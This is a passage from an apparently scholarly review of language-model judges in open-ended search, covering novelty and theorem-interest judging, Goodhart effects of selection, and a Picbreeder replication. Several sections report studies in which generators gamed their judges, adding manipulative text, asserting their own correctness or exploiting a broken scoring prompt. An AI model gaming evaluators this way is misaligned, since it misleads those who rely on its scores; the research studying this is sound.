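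*Think-Probe-Respond* (Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa, 2026) found the same mismatch in six newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models gave mostly middling scores, and five of the six never correctly identified an idea at either extreme. Their scores differed from the reviewers' by 0.8 to 1.0 points on average, while always answering 3 would have given an average error of 0.86. An archive that depends on such scores could not find its most original ideas or discard its most obvious copies.

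To correct this, Schopf and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict the reviewers' score from the model's internal activations at the end of its reasoning. Across nine open-weight models, the average F1 over the five scores was 22.3% higher, in relative terms, than with the best alternative method. The results were still between 20 and 25 out of 100, compared with about 18 for random guessing. The method also needs access to a model's activations, which the developers of closed models do not provide.

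### Looking up earlier work

Novelty depends on what already exists, so a model might judge it better when given related papers. In the pairwise tests on the mixed set, supplying five abstracts raised the scores of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 by 10.7 points each but made no statistically reliable difference to the other four judges.

Retrieved papers can also mislead the judge. In pointwise judging of the mixed set, they turned 22 of GPT-5.4's correct verdicts into wrong ones. One generated idea proposed a system that learns about taste and smell from images, language and molecular structure. Without the papers, GPT-5.4 correctly judged it a broad combination of known parts. With them, it judged the idea novel because none of the five papers covered the whole combination. It made the opposite error on a human paper that joined two known ways of measuring the distance between probability distributions.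 Reviewers praised the combination, but GPT-5.4 judged it a direct synthesis, and so not novel, because each part appeared in a different abstract. The prompt may have encouraged both errors by defining novelty in relation to the papers supplied.

Better searching did not solve the problem. Sternlicht and colleagues gave a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, unlimited web searches and its highest reasoning setting. Its pointwise score was 78, 11 points below Opus 4.6 with the simpler method, and it cost ten times as much. More reasoning did not reliably help either. GPT-5.4's pointwise scores were about 6 points higher with low reasoning effort than with high.

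Two dedicated novelty checkers also did worse than a plain prompt. Idea Novelty Checker retrieves papers, ranks them and compares the idea with the top ten. The checker in AI Scientist, a system for automating research, searches repeatedly until it reaches a verdict. With Opus 4.6 on the human-only set, Idea Novelty Checker scored 56.0 and cost $30 for the whole set, while AI Scientist's checker scored 65.2 and cost $78. Opus 4.6 with a plain prompt and low reasoning effort scored 73.9 for $2.43. The comparison somewhat favours the plain prompt because it used the same standard for novelty as the labels, while the checkers kept their original instructions.

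The checkers made opposite mistakes even when both used GPT-5.4. Judging from their scores, AI Scientist's checker rejected about four fifths of the novel human ideas, while Idea Novelty Checker accepted about four fifths of the less novel ones. A search using the first would discard most of its best stepping stones, and one using the second would fill its archive with ideas that reviewers had already seen.

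## Theorems: model judgments compared with what mathematicians single out

A proof checker can't determine which theorems are worth having, but mathematicians leave a record of their choices in the results they highlight, teach and name. In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) used this record to test how well a language-model judge recognises the theorems that people single out.

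### Three records of people's choices

The main test used Mathlib, the largest library of mathematics written for the proof checker Lean. Gangloff removed software-generated material and gave each of the remaining 237,115 theorems three yes-or-no labels.

- **Marked:** the notes at the top of the theorem's file include it among the main results. This applies to 3,205 theorems.
- **Listed:** the theorem appears on one of four lists kept alongside Mathlib, such as a list of 100 famous theorems or the topics of an undergraduate degree.
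- **Named:** the theorem's description calls it by a name, such as "Fermat's little theorem". This applies to 1,684 theorems.

The labels reflect quite different choices of theorem. For any two labels, at most 10% of the theorems that have either one have both.

Gangloff then computed 15 features of each theorem, all available as soon as someone has proved it. They include the length of the statement, the length of the proof relative to the statement, the longest chain of earlier results beneath the theorem, the range of subfields its proof draws on, and its similarity to earlier theorems. Some features use a language model to measure how predictable the text is, but none of them involves a model's opinion. A statistical method called logistic regression gave each feature a weight, and a theorem's score is the weighted sum:

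score(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + w₁₅φ₁₅(x)

Here φᵢ(x) is the theorem's percentile on feature i within its subfield. Gangloff fitted the weights on some files and tested them on others.

The judge was Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from 2024. Gangloff prompted it to rate how significant working mathematicians would consider a theorem, from 0 for a routine lemma to 9 for a famous landmark. Gangloff hid the theorems' names, since a name can reveal how famous a result is.

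Gangloff compared the two methods using AUROC, the chance that a labelled theorem scores higher than an unlabelled one from the same subfield. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| | Marked | Listed | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later use in other proofs | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| Proof length relative to statement length | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Longest chain of earlier results | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
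| All 15 features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Judge shown the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Features and judge together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

The features beat the judge on all three labels, but they used the proofs, which the judge had not seen. When Gangloff showed the judge the proofs of about 24,000 theorems, its scores rose by 0.03 to 0.05. On those theorems it scored 0.761, 0.820 and 0.794, against 0.748, 0.775 and 0.812 for the features. The only difference larger than the margin of error was the judge's lead on listed theorems. Combining the two still gave the best results, so they capture partly different information.

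These scores are less impressive than they look because singled-out theorems are rare. With an AUROC of 0.813, the average marked theorem in a subfield with 10,000 unmarked ones would rank below about 1,870 of them. Some of those may be interesting results that nobody marked, but a search that relied on this ranking would also keep many ordinary lemmas.

### What the judge knows

Gangloff concludes that the judge does well on listed theorems because it has learned the canon, meaning the results that mathematicians teach, survey and treat as landmarks. If it had only memorized famous statements, Gangloff argues, its lead would be largest on the lists of landmark theorems and disappear on the undergraduate curriculum. Instead, the lead was about the same on every list, and the judge had no lead on named theorems. This argument isn't decisive, because a model trained on textbooks will have seen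 the undergraduate theorems many times. On either explanation, the advantage comes from information about how people regard existing mathematics, which doesn't exist for a newly invented theorem.

In a separate test on research papers, the judge predicted which of a paper's results its authors had stated in the introduction. Its AUROC was 0.702 on 1,418 papers posted after the judge's release and 0.674 on older papers, which shows that it does not depend on having read the particular paper. Gangloff attributes the rise to more complete source files for the newer papers. The features reached only 0.590 on the new papers, because an informal proof leaves most of its dependencies unstated and a program cannot compute them. The judge is therefore more useful where nobody has formalised the mathematics.

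### Shared and individual taste

A single judge can represent human interest only if people largely agree about what is interesting. To measure this, Gangloff treated the people behind each label as a group and split that group's weights into two parts:

group's weights = shared weights + group's own deviation

The share is the fraction of a group's above-chance AUROC that remains when the shared weights replace its own:

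share = (AUROC with shared weights − 0.5) / (AUROC with own weights − 0.5)

For marked theorems, the share is (0.758 − 0.5) / (0.783 − 0.5), or 91%. It is 99% for listed theorems and 98% for named ones. The shared weights favour theorems whose proofs are long relative to their statements, rest on deep chains of earlier results and draw on several subfields.

These percentages somewhat overstate the agreement, because Gangloff fitted the shared weights to all three groups' choices. A stricter test fits the weights to one label and uses them to predict another. By the same formula, they keep between 73% and 95% of the signal. The agreement also extends partly beyond Mathlib. In Metamath, a library with a different logic and community, Mathlib's shared weights predicted a list of famous theorems almost as well as weights fitted to Metamath itself. But Mathlib's weights ranked theorems with descriptive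 names, such as "commutative law", below the rest.

Giving each subfield, such as algebra or probability, its own weights did not improve the predictions. Gangloff also estimated the personal deviations of about 500 prolific authors, separately from each half of an author's papers. The two estimates had an average correlation of 0.15 to 0.27, compared with 0.04 to 0.05 for random sets of papers from the same field. Personal taste is therefore real, but accounting for it improved predictions of an author's choices by only 0.008. All these results concern tastes that the features can capture, so people might still disagree about elegance or surprise.

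### Theorems that nobody has selected yet

Mathematicians don't always single out a theorem because it is interesting. A theorem may be on a curriculum because it is easy to teach, or have a name to credit whoever proved it first. Gangloff replies that these distortions affect different labels, so a pattern found in all three labels is unlikely to come from a single distortion.

A larger problem in applying the results to open-ended search is that somebody had already thought every theorem in the test worth writing down, whereas a generator would also produce many pointless variations. Gangloff tested this by having a language model write special cases, weaker versions, generalisations and trivial variants of 1,467 singled-out theorems. Gangloff kept only the variants that a prover could prove, which left a median of six candidates per group, including the original. The judge ranked the original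 first in 34% of groups, compared with 21% for random choice.

The features seemed to do much better, finding the original in 55% of groups, but most of their success came from the text just before the theorem in its file, which was written to lead up to the theorem and so gave away the answer. Without that text, the features found the original in 33% of groups, and even this gain came largely from recognising how the model writes variants. An archive that keeps the best of several similar candidates would depend on this kind of choice.

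Definitions were even harder. The judge scored only 0.549 at picking out the main definitions in Mathlib's files, compared with 0.609 for the features and 0.677 for measures of later use. A definition is a clear example of a stepping stone, because it matters mostly for the theorems it makes possible. The form of a definition also didn't help predict how much people would use it later.

The second judge in the study, Llama 3.1 70B, agreed closely with the first, so the findings don't depend on one model. But both judges were older models, and a newer one might do better on variants and definitions.

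### Formulas for mathematical interest

Many systems that invent mathematics use a single formula instead of a judge. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) describes Minimo, an agent that poses its own conjectures and tries to make them hard but still provable. Another common measure is proof length divided by statement length, which *Compression is all you need* (2026) calls "deductive compression". A short statement with a long proof scores high on this measure.

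That ratio has clear counterexamples. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes a few lines, while a routine calculation can take pages. *Compression is all you need* discusses a family of theorems, one for each k, that a formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 shorter than k symbols. A short statement can specify an enormous k, but the length of the proof must grow at least in proportion to the square root of k. Raising k therefore increases the ratio without adding an idea, much as collecting more wood produced new tasks in Crafter.

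Counting how often other proofs use a result works no better. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Network Structure of Mathlib*, found that the second most used item is the rule that everything equals itself, with 69,580 uses. The Chinese remainder theorem, a classic of number theory, is not in the top 100. In Gangloff's study, later use added nothing to the 15 features for theorems, although it was the best guide for definitions.

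### Learning a measure from a textbook

Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, searched for a measure of interestingness instead of choosing one by hand. Their program starts with a few definitions, combines them by fixed rules into new definitions and conjectures, and sends the conjectures to a prover. It uses the measure to choose what to build on. GPT-4o-mini wrote candidate measures as short pieces of code, and an evolutionary search kept those that led the program to rediscover the most items from a set of 180 taken from a number theory textbook.

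The table shows the average number of items rediscovered in a one-minute run that began with basic arithmetic.

| Measure of interest | Items rediscovered |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.44 |
| Hand-written novelty formula | 5.14 |
| Preference for concepts built in few steps | 8.55 |
| Best of 64 measures written by GPT-4o | 9.45 |
| Evolved measures | 22.41 |
| Evolved measures with reusable subroutines | 23.98 |

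GPT-4o's typical attempt scored 6.46, less than the simple preference for concepts built in few steps. The evolved measures came from a smaller model but scored more than twice as high as GPT-4o's best attempt, because the smaller model's attempts were selected using an exact score. The difference between the two evolved versions is too small to mean much, since results varied widely between runs.

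The exact score here counts rediscoveries, so it rewards a measure for leading to mathematics that people already value. It cannot show whether the same measure would identify a good concept that no textbook contains. Even the best measures clearly overrated equality, and so filled the program's theories with redundant or empty statements.

### Asking people directly

Other researchers have asked people for ratings, because recorded choices don't show why people made them. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) had 63 people with some background in mathematics rate competition problems from 0 to 100 for interest and difficulty, and compared the average ratings with those of 12 language models. The models' ratings accounted for 48% to 78% of the variation in people's ratings of interest. Ratings from one random half of the human group accounted for 72% of the variation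 in the other half's, so the best models did about as well as could be expected. But there were only 18 problems, and one was "What is 28 + 13?", which may have made agreement easier.

The models' reasons for finding problems interesting were less like people's. For people, interest and difficulty were only moderately related, and one accounted for 47% of the variation in the other on average. For reasoning models, the figure was at least 90%. A judge of this kind may be rating little more than difficulty, which Minimo's formula also rewards.

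Agreement also fell sharply when models had written the problems. The best judge's ratings of these problems had a correlation of 0.34 with people's, which accounts for only about 11% of the variation and could be due to chance. Models that agreed well with people about human-written problems did not reliably agree with them about generated ones. The models were better at writing interesting problems than at judging which were best. People found many of the generated problems interesting, giving them average ratings of about 60 once the researchers had removed the invalid ones.

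Systems that generate conjectures already rely on such judges. *MECA* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses critic agents to assess a conjecture's research value as other agents revise it. *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (Kambhamettu, Krashen and Ungar, 2026) offers a small test of newer judges on conjectures. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote two conjectures from each of 30 mathematics papers, one after being instructed to map how related theorems build on each other and one without that instruction. For a paper on the game Wythoff Nim, the agent without the map proposed a refinement for that game, while the agent with the map proposed a result covering a family of related games.

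GPT-6.1 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 then judged each pair in both orders, using referee reports from other model calls. They preferred the conjecture based on the map 50 times and the other one 29 times, and changed their choice with the order the remaining 11 times. A mathematician who had written 12 of the papers compared the conjectures for those papers without knowing how the agents had produced them, and agreed with the majority of the judges on 9. This is encouraging, but random choices would match the mathematician on at least 9 of the 12 about 7% of the time.

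The judges rated the conjectures based on the map as more significant and ambitious, but less plausible. Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that language models may favour conjectures that merely sound ambitious. Nobody has yet proved any of the conjectures, and the referee model rejected some as false or already known.

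## What selection does when the judge makes mistakes

A judge that favours conjectures which merely sound ambitious does little harm if it rates 30 pairs and a mathematician then reads the winners. In a search, the same judge may rate thousands of candidates, and the program builds new candidates from the highest-rated ones. Selection then accumulates candidates the judge overrated along with the good ones. The amount of harm depends on the kind of mistakes the judge makes.

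### Choosing the best of a thousand

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the mildest case. Suppose a generator produces 1,000 candidates whose true values follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If an exact scorer picks the best one, its value lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. Now suppose a judge's score is the true value plus a random error, which is also normal and unrelated to the candidate. If the error's standard deviation is s times that of the true values, the judge's pick has an average true value of

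3.24 / √(1 + s²).

When the error is as large as the spread in true value, s is 1 and the result is 2.29, about 71% of the benefit of exact scoring. But the winner's average score is 4.58, so half of its apparent lead is error.

Rare, large errors do more harm. A second judge might score 995 of the candidates exactly but add 6 standard deviations to the other five, which share some feature unrelated to quality, such as a confident phrase. One of those five will almost always win, and its average true value is only 1.16, the expected best of five. Yet this judge would look better than the first on a random sample of candidates, because its scores correlate with true value at 0.92, compared with 0.71 for the first.

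*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that the average true value of candidates above a score threshold can grow without limit as the threshold rises. The proof assumes that true value has no upper limit, that errors are independent of true value, and that very large errors become rare fast enough, as they do under a normal distribution. If large errors are more common, the highest scores can come mostly from errors, and a stricter threshold may stop helping.

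A real judge's errors probably depend on what the generator writes. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of the true value, noise, and a bias that depends on the response. A generator can learn to write responses that the bias favors, which it can't do with noise.

The amount of selection matters too. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that picking the best of n samples largely avoids the most severe failures, because the achievable score grows only with a power of the logarithm of n. An evolving archive applies more selection than this, because each round starts from earlier winners. A feature shared by five of the first thousand candidates may appear in most of the next thousand.

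### Why a good test result can mislead

Researchers usually check a judge by how well it agrees with reference scores on a fixed set of examples. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would accept. But choosing the answer that GPT-5 scored highest achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choice would have achieved.

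GPT-5's scores agreed with the reference scores mostly because some prompts attract worse answers than others, and both sets of scores reflected this. That does not help in choosing between answers to the same prompt, where the correlation was 0.27 and GPT-5 gave two thirds of the pairs identical scores. This harder comparison arises in an archive whenever a new story competes with a similar one for the same cell.

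In a separate test on pairs of answers, asking GPT-5 to compare the two directly achieved 61% of the possible gain, against 21% for scoring each answer on its own, though some of the pairs were easy.

Even high agreement on comparisons between similar candidates would not show how a judge performs once a generator adapts to it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate a larger one, then trained generators to earn high scores from the small judges. One small judge scored answers immediately, using written criteria, and another reasoned first. They agreed with the larger judge almost equally, at 89.7 and 89.3 on a scale where 100 is perfect.

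The generators trained on the first judge earned high scores from it but poor ones from the larger judge. Those trained on the second eventually earned high scores from both by avoiding the task and adding text that manipulated the judge. One such generator, a small Llama model, beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons judged by GPT-4.1. Using a stronger model from another developer as the judge would therefore not have exposed the failure.

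### When few proposals are new

A judge can also let an archive deteriorate without anything learning to exploit it. In a second illustration, again with invented numbers, a judge accepts 90% of new items and 20% of near-copies. If p is the share of proposals that are new, the share of admitted items that are new is

0.9p / (0.9p + 0.2(1 − p)).

When half the proposals are new, 82% of those the judge admits are new. When only 5% are new, that share falls to 19%, even though the judge is as accurate as before on both new items and near-copies and would still score 85% on a test with equal numbers of each. To bring the share back to 82%, the judge would have to accept only about 1% of near-copies.

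The share of new proposals may well fall during a long run, because the generator uses up its easiest ideas and near-copies admitted to the archive become parents. The archive can therefore drift towards superficial novelty even if the judge does not change.

This can happen even when the acceptance rate looks healthy. Near the end of Lu, Hu and Clune's 5,000-round search for new tasks, GPT-4o's filter still accepted about 20% of proposals. The judge in this illustration would accept 20% even if every proposal were a near-copy, though GPT-4o's filter may have been stricter.

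### Images that satisfied a classifier

Quality-diversity search had exploitable judges well before language models were used as judges. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), Nguyen and colleagues used MAP-Elites to evolve images for the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each category, the program kept the image that a neural network assigned to it with the most confidence. Many of the images it kept were unrecognisable to people, although the network was highly confident about them.

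The same approach also produced successes. *Hierarchical Behavioral Repertoires with Unsupervised Descriptors* (2018) describes the Innovation Engine, in which the same team used a network's labels as the categories and its confidence as the measure of quality. The Innovation Engine generated images that did look like strawberries, televisions and doughnuts. Networks gave high confidence scores to both recognisable and meaningless images, so a person had to look at them to tell them apart.

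Some of the fooling images came from the same kind of image-generating network used in Picbreeder, where human selection had produced recognisable images. The problem persists with newer judges, as vision-language models have favoured noisy images in later Picbreeder runs.

### Judge scores and independent scores side by side

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied this problem with reward models, which are trained on preference data to score text. It used the scores of a second, "gold" model as a proxy for true quality. As optimisation against the reward model continued, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. The size of the reward model helped predict the height of the peak.

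Most of the newer experiments also use reinforcement learning, which changes the generator. An archive search usually leaves the generator unchanged and selects among its outputs, so the number of training steps before a failure does not apply to it. The experiments do show what a generator can produce when it is trained only to satisfy a judge.

Judges can work very well at first. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a small model on school mathematics problems, rewarding it only according to a model's estimate of whether each answer was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when the reward was based on the true answers. When they continued training well past that point, accuracy collapsed while the judge's reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic and consisted mostly of claims that they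 were correct.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found no useful first phase on the same set of problems. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. Zhou had prevented the generator from reasoning to keep accuracy low, and even rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by only 3 percentage points. The generator therefore had little way to gain acceptance except by making its wrong answers more convincing. The gap between acceptance and accuracy cannot exceed the share of answers that are wrong, and it was about 9 percentage points in a test where the generator reasoned and started at 84% accuracy. The risk is therefore greatest in searches at the edge of what a generator can do, where more of its answers are wrong.

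The same happened without any training. Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each coding problem and choose the one it rated best. Compared with taking a single program, this widened the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the pass rate on hidden tests from 20 to 59 percentage points, while the pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%.

Open-ended answers have no hidden test, so researchers compare a cheap judge with a stronger one. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical and science questions with GPT-4o mini as the judge, and tracked its progress with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) also used GPT-4o mini as the training judge, and tested their medical model on HealthBench, a separate benchmark.

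| Experiment | Independent score peaked | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, medicine | Step 240, at 31% | Fell to about 28% by step 600, while the training judge's score rose to 72% |
| Yang and colleagues, science | Near step 200, at 67.5% | Fell to about 46% by step 600 |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, medicine | Step 200 | Lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450 |

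Human ratings can follow the same course. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), people rated a conventionally trained model as improved after 79 steps and much worse after 158, while the reward model's score kept rising.

*Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (Yang and Shi, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a search for research ideas. Its generators made claims about how the settings of a neural network interact, for example that one change helps more when another setting is high. Existing tables recorded the results for every combination of settings, so a program could check each claim exactly. An optimiser then adjusted the generators' instructions and workflow to raise Claude Opus's ratings for novelty and quality.

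The optimiser had only three rounds, with three new versions in each. The version it produced still raised the judge's ratings for all three generators on both sets of tables, and it cut the share of true claims by 46% to 68%. Less obvious claims may be false more often, which could explain part of the drop. But on one of the two sets, the drop also appeared when Yang and Shi compared claims of the same type. The main limitation is that the result comes from a single run of the optimiser.

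Selection had a better outcome in another part of the study, where the optimiser's target was true claims that other models considered unlikely. The optimiser arrived at a simple procedure in which the generator drafted 30 claims and then chose 10 of them in a separate call. Compared with asking for ten claims directly, this raised the share of true claims from 79% to 83% with Claude Sonnet on one set of tables. It also raised the number of true claims per run, relative to what a panel of models expected, by 1.77. This second gain was not statistically clear when Sonnet's own expectations replaced the panel's. Still, a model's choices seem to have helped here, when it made them using a procedure shaped by an exact score.

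Two systems rely on judges more directly. *Evolution without an Oracle* (2025) reports that an evolutionary search guided only by a language-model judge produced better and more complex solutions than a single attempt. This fits the early part of the curves above, where true and judged quality rise together. *Debate as Reward* (2026) describes a generator of research ideas that found many ways to exploit its judge during training. In one, the judge supplied an idea missing from the proposal and then gave the proposal credit for it. The developers tried more than 50 prompting strategies for the judge and eventually had several models deliberate over each proposal.

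### Adding more judges

If different judges make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel many of them. The benefit depends on how often they make the same ones. When k judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent judges they are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to only 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise this number above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member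 71.8%. On two similar tests, the best member beat the panel.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges were slightly more independent on a different task, where ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Mixing model families, prompts or training seeds did not remove the shared errors.

In the first illustration, averaging nine judges with independent errors would raise the winner's true value from 2.29 to 3.08. With Kohli's correlation, it would rise to about 2.68, still a worthwhile gain. These estimates assume that the errors stay the same while the search runs, but a search selects for the errors that the judges share.

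Experiments with reward models had already pointed to this limit. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that combining several reward models reduced exploitation without eliminating it. Rentschler and Roberts averaged four judges and saw the same late collapse in accuracy. Zhou trained a generator against judges from three families and required them all to agree. The share of the generator's wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a fourth judge, not used in training, rose from 56% to 85%.

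### Changing the judge or its question

A stronger judge helps more than a larger number of similar ones. Mahmoud and colleagues used three frontier models to check the criteria that a training judge had newly marked as satisfied. When GPT-4o mini was the judge in medicine, the share of these criteria that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%, and the HealthBench score was still improving when training ended.

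The stronger judge could not make up for what its criteria left out. The three frontier models preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of prompts when they used the criteria, but preferred the untrained model's on 78% when they judged overall quality without them. Training had made the answers more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate.

Replacing or varying the judge during a run gives the generator a less stable target. Yang and colleagues randomly left out some of the judge's criteria at each training step. In science, leaving out about half of them reduced the later fall in the independent score from 21.5 points to 16.4, so most of the loss remained. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) trained a new reward model in each round and found less exploitation over time, but the improvement levelled off after about three rounds.

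More training data for the judge also brings diminishing returns. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the best true score a generator reached grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases that square root by only 40%.

The largest improvement in any of these studies came from changing what the judge did. In Zhou's experiments, a judge told to recompute the answer still accepted 72% of wrong answers. Requiring it to write down its own answer before comparing cut this to 1.2%. The method works only if the judge can solve the problem, and it made the weakest judge worse at checking code. It also needs an answer to compare with, which a question such as "is this story original?" does not have.

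### Outside checks and stopping early

Where exact answers exist, even a few can help maintain accuracy during training. Rentschler and Roberts gave the judge the correct answers to some of the training problems. With answers to 10% of the problems, accuracy remained stable during long training, and with 1% it fell only slightly.

Human checks could play a similar role in an archive search, and checking a small part of the archive can be enough to detect a large change. In the second illustration, a person who examined 20 admitted items would find about 16 new ones at the start and about 4 after the drift. A random sample is good for detecting this kind of widespread decline. Rare, large errors collect among the highest-rated items, so the person should check those too. In QDAIF, for example, the ratings at the very top of the scale were no longer related to readers' ratings.

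A check also has to be able to overrule the judge. After months of running systems that automatically rewrite prompts, Wahi (2026) recommends in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* that a failed mechanical check should always override a model's approval. But mechanical checks can fail too. In one of Wahi's early systems, the optimiser replaced a judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The software could not read the resulting answers, so it recorded a middling score for each. Those scores happened to be closer to the reference scores, so the system adopted the broken prompt as an improvement.

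Stopping early avoids the worst damage if somebody knows when to stop. The training judge's score can't be used to decide this, since it was still rising when quality fell. Mahmoud and colleagues found a possible signal based on how much the generator's answers would change if it were shown the judge's criteria. In every run, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the independent panel's score. Measuring it requires access to the generator's probabilities. Because it tracks the effect of training, it also has no obvious counterpart in a search that leaves the generator unchanged.

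Stopping also defeats the purpose of an open-ended search. For an archive search, a less drastic option is to save copies of the archive, return to the last one that passed a human check, and continue from there with a different judge. When repeated attempts to fix a prompt fail, Wahi's system similarly restores the last version that worked.

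## Picbreeder: vision-language models take the place of human users

Most of the experiments on exploitable judges compared a model with an exact score or with a stronger model. Picbreeder allows a comparison with people, because the site kept the ancestry of the pictures its visitors bred. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the site and replaced the visitors with a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text. A program still generates the pictures by making random changes, and the model only chooses among them. If the archive fills up with similar pictures, the model's choices are therefore the most likely cause.

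### How a model plays Picbreeder

The pictures come from the same kind of small network as on the original site, called a compositional pattern-producing network. Its inputs are a point's horizontal position, vertical position and distance from the centre. Each node applies a simple function, such as a cosine. The cosine of the horizontal position is the same at equal distances to the left and right of the centre, so the network can use it to produce symmetrical shapes, such as a face. Over a wider range the cosine repeats, which produces stripes. The NEAT algorithm evolves the networks, as in the maze experiments.

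A session has five steps.

1. The model receives 100 pictures from the archive, 20 from each of five groups: the top-rated, the best-rated recent ones, the most branched, the latest and a random selection. It chooses one to branch from, or starts with random networks.
2. The program produces 15 pictures. If the model chose to branch, these are altered copies of its choice, along with an exact copy.
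3. The model picks one or more of the 15 as parents, and the program breeds the next 15 from them. The model can also switch colour on or off and make the random changes larger or smaller.
4. At the twentieth generation, the model chooses one picture to publish and gives it a title.
5. After every five publications, once the archive holds 100 pictures, a fresh copy of the model rates a sample of the archive from 1 to 5. These ratings determine which pictures later sessions receive as top-rated.

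Each session uses a fresh copy of the model, so only the archive carries over between sessions. Earle and colleagues at first let the model decide when to publish. It published quickly and often submitted every small variation of a picture it already favored, even after a warning not to, so they fixed each session at 20 generations. This is close to the human average of 22, although half of the human sessions lasted 11 generations or fewer and the longest lasted 765.

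Earle and colleagues describe the search as having no explicit objective, but they give the model one by instructing it to breed images that "resemble familiar real-world objects". The original site let visitors follow their own interests. The model's objective is very broad, but it gives the model a reason to prefer a clear fox to a strange shape that might evolve into something else.

### Four measures of an archive

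The human archive contains 9,758 pictures that people published before the site closed around 2016. The records are in order of publication, so human and model archives can be compared at the same size. Earle and colleagues used four measures.

Semantic recall measures how well the archive covers a list of 1,824 nouns for things a picture could show. A model turns the nouns and the pictures into embeddings. For each noun, the program finds the closest picture and records how close it is. The score combines these values over all the nouns. Earle and colleagues describe the values as distances but treat higher scores as better, so the published figures are presumably similarities.

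Visual coverage measures how widely the pictures differ in appearance. The program picks one picture at random, then the picture farthest from it, then the one farthest from both, and continues until it has 100 representatives. The score is the largest distance from any remaining picture to its nearest representative. A score of r means the archive contains 101 pictures that are all at least r apart from each other. In an archive of 2,000, the other 1,899 could be copies of these without lowering the score.

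Semantic coverage applies the same calculation to captions of the pictures. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a one-sentence caption for each picture, and another model turns the captions into embeddings.

Tree balance measures how evenly descendants are divided among the branches of the archive's family tree. Random branching produces a well-balanced tree, so a higher score is not necessarily better.

Earle and colleagues ran each setting six times with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each run had 2,000 sessions, each producing one picture. The table gives the averages. By default, the model had no assigned personality, and its memory covered only the current and previous steps.

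| Setting | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything random | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
| Model, default setting | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |
| 25% of breeding choices random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
| 75% of breeding choices random | 0.084 | 0.639 | 0.706 | 0.303 |
| All breeding choices random | 0.082 | 0.610 | 0.700 | 0.275 |
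| No memory | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 | 0.305 |
| Memory of 2 earlier steps | 0.083 | 0.583 | 0.675 | 0.339 |
| Memory of 10 earlier steps | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.661 | 0.331 |
| Memory of the whole session | 0.083 | 0.595 | 0.697 | 0.350 |
| 10 personalities | 0.086 | 0.605 | 0.698 | 0.373 |
| 100 personalities | 0.089 | 0.659 | 0.710 | 0.473 |
| 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |

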